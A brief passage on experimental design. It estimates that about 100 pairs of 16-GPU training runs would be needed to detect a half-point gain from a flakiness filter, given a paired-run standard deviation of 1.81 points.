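Measuring the benefit of a flakiness filter directly would take a lot of compute because the effect is probably small. In Yan and colleagues' comparison, the differences between paired training runs had a standard deviation of 1.81 points. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 100 pairs of runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of half a point. Each run in their comparison used 16 GPUs.
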